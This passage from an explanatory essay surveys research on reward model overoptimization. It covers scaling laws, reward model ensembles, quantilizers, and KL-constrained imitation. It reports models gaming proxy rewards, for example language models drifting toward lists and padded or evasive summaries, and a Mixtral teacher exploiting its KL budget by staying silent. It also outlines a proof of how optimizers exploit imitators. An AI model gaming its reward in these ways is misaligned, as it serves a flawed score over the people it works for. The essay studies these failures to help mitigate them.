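for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n formula came from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

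Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the answer with the highest proxy score from about 1,400. It falls back to its starting level at d = 5, which corresponds to about 200 billion answers. Beyond that, the formula predicts that the answer with the highest proxy score would be worse than one picked at random.

Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. The decline didn't start noticeably sooner with a more capable language model, which is mildly reassuring, though the comparison covered only two model sizes.

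Random error alone can't easily explain why the gold score fell. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise of the same size, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. But choosing a higher proxy score still raises the expected gold score, however large the noise is. For the gold score to fall, the errors must either be systematic or follow a different pattern, such as one that produces extreme errors more often than a bell curve does.

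Removing the separate reward model does not help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences. With GPT-4 judging quality, the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

Stopping before the peak requires knowing where it is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect. The paper still describes accurate scaling laws as a goal.

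### Asking several judges

If one reward model can be wrong in an exploitable way, we could train several and distrust any answer they disagree about. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tried this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using five reward models and three ways of combining their scores. Suppose the models score two answers as follows.

| | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
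|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Answer B | 3.5 from all five | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The mean prefers A because of one enthusiastic model. The other two rules are conservative and prefer B.

Their setup was similar to that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels, because human annotators often disagree. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, neither conservative rule showed any overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

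Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The conservative rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for KL divergence from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

These are good results, but the five reward models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the examples. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether more variety among the reward models would help. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each network for each of three tasks.

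The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their average accuracy did not predict how much they would disagree. When two reward models from different pretrained networks each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on two of the tasks. Reinforcement learning made the disagreement worse.

Variety among the reward models helped. On a Reddit summarization task, best-of-n sampling with a single large reward model beat the original language model 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble built from one pretrained network and to 90% with an ensemble built from five.

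But some errors remained because every member of the ensemble made them. In the experiment on helpful answers, about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, with no sign that people preferred them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original post. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that says little contains few mistakes.

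Taking the lowest score can't prevent this, because if all five reward models overrate an answer, the lowest score is also too high. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers but can be unanimously wrong far from the training data, which is where optimization pushes. The papaya learner's surviving rules were also unanimously wrong when they all rejected the good green soft papaya.

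The two studies conflict less than they might seem to. Coste and colleagues measured success with another reward model, the gold model, which wouldn't count excessive length as a fault if it overrated long answers itself. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect directly, measuring more overoptimization with a judge that hadn't been trained on the same preference data than with one that had. They also examined the outputs for specific faults, so I give their more pessimistic conclusion more weight.

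Running several reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to estimate the uncertainty from one reward model instead. Eisenstein and colleagues object that analytical methods of this kind cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons. If the network learned a poor representation of answers in pretraining, the estimate won't reflect that.

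### Searching less

Rare errors become dangerous in a long search, so another option is to limit the search. Taylor and colleagues call this mild optimization, where a system stops once it has achieved its goal fairly well. Jessica Taylor had already proposed a specific version, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a market crash.

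A quantilizer needs a base distribution D of actions that are usually safe, such as the actions people take. It ranks these actions by a given score, keeps the top fraction q (say, 1%), and picks one of those at random in proportion to its probability under D.

We can then limit the harm without knowing what might go wrong. The quantilizer gives an action a either zero probability or at most D(a)/q, because it has divided the probabilities of the actions it kept by their total, q. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be a cost that the score leaves out, and suppose its average under D is k. Then

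expected cost ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = k/q.

So a 1% quantilizer is, on average, at most 100 times as harmful as the behaviour it started from. For the burrito designs, where one accepted design in a million is poisonous, this gives the following limits.

| Share kept, q | Average score | Greatest chance of poison |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
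| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |

The limits hold even if every poisonous design outscores every safe one. A full search through a billion designs would find one that scores above 6, but nothing would limit the chance that it is poisonous. At q = one in a million, the quantilizer's limit reaches 100%, so it offers no guarantee either.

Long tasks weaken the bound. If the system quantilizes each step separately with q = 1%, it can make a harmful sequence of three steps up to a million times more likely (100³). It can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but then it needs a reliable distribution over them.

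Carey analysed when the method works in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019). The guarantee covers harms that the score misses, but it can fail when the score misses large benefits. A few of the demonstrated actions might do enough unmeasured good to make up for harm done by the others, and the quantilizer may drop those few. In that case, either copying the demonstrations or fully optimizing the score has a better guarantee.

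Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel but earned points for leaning forward, and full optimization made it lean until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

The quantilizers did better than full optimization on all three tasks. They did substantially better than imitation of the human players only on the hopping task with q = 1%, and somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory offered a useful guarantee only for pinball, but changing q had no clear effect there. The experiment had only 380 recorded pinball games, and 1% of that is about four, which may be too few to learn from.

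### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models instead penalize or cap the KL divergence between the model they are optimizing and a base model that imitates human text. This protects less than quantilization does. A quantilizer limits the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities, which also keeps its KL divergence from its base distribution to at most log(1/q). A limit on KL divergence restricts only the average log ratio, so some individual ratios can still be very large.

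Suppose the base model has a one in a million chance of doing something harmful. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,026, whose KL divergence from the base model is at most 10 nats, can raise that chance to at most 2.2%. An optimizer constrained only by the same 10-nat limit can raise it to 76%.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. The penalty didn't let the model reach a higher gold score for the same KL divergence.

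*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, raises a deeper objection. Even if the people being imitated would never take a certain action, an imitator trained on only some of their behaviour can't rule it out. It has to give that action some probability, which an optimizer can exploit.

Their proof uses an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as a possible description of the person, with shorter programs more probable.

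1. Take any program that describes the person well.
2. Change it so that it behaves the same way until some event E that has never happened, and then follows a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. Past behaviour can't count against the changed program, because E hasn't happened yet.
4. If the change adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator must give the changed version about 1/2²⁰, or one millionth, of the original's probability.

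Once E happens, the optimizer can follow the high-reward plan for a one-time penalty of about 20 bits (13.9 nats), however long the plan continues. The construction is similar to the imaginary "doom model" that makes Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent cautious, but here it gives the optimizer a way to pursue high reward.

More training data barely helps. Simple events that have never happened become harder to find as the data grows, but the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

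They also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. An optimized copy of the model played a teacher and the original played a student. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and its total KL divergence from the original model over the conversation had a fixed limit.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the original model also gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time.

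If a policy uses 10 nats to force one outcome, that outcome had a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000 under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. If they are right, the policy moved further from human behaviour than its KL budget suggests.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but the model didn't find it by working out an optimal plan, as the proof assumes. The ideal imitator also gives weight to far more possibilities than any real network does, so a real network might assign the dangerous plan a much lower probability, or a higher one.

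The theorem is less of a problem for a quantilizer. If the imitator gives a harmful plan a probability of one in a million, a 1% quantilizer over whole plans still limits that plan's probability to one in 10,000. However, the imitator's errors now count towards the base risk, and a system that never goes beyond the best 1% of human-like plans may be less capable than its developers want.

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the imitator. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. If three such models give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0%, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0%, and no optimizer with a finite KL limit can take it. This applies the conservative concept to probabilities, taking the minimum across models instead of requiring every rule to accept.

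If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A system that stays within 10 nats of the imitator therefore also stays within 10 nats of the person. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the system can ask for help with the remaining probability. In the underlying theory of imitation, the chance of asking falls towards zero over time.

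Nobody can run this imitator exactly, because it has to consider too many models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards approximating it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. The five reward models that all came to favour lists show how an ensemble can fail to cover them.
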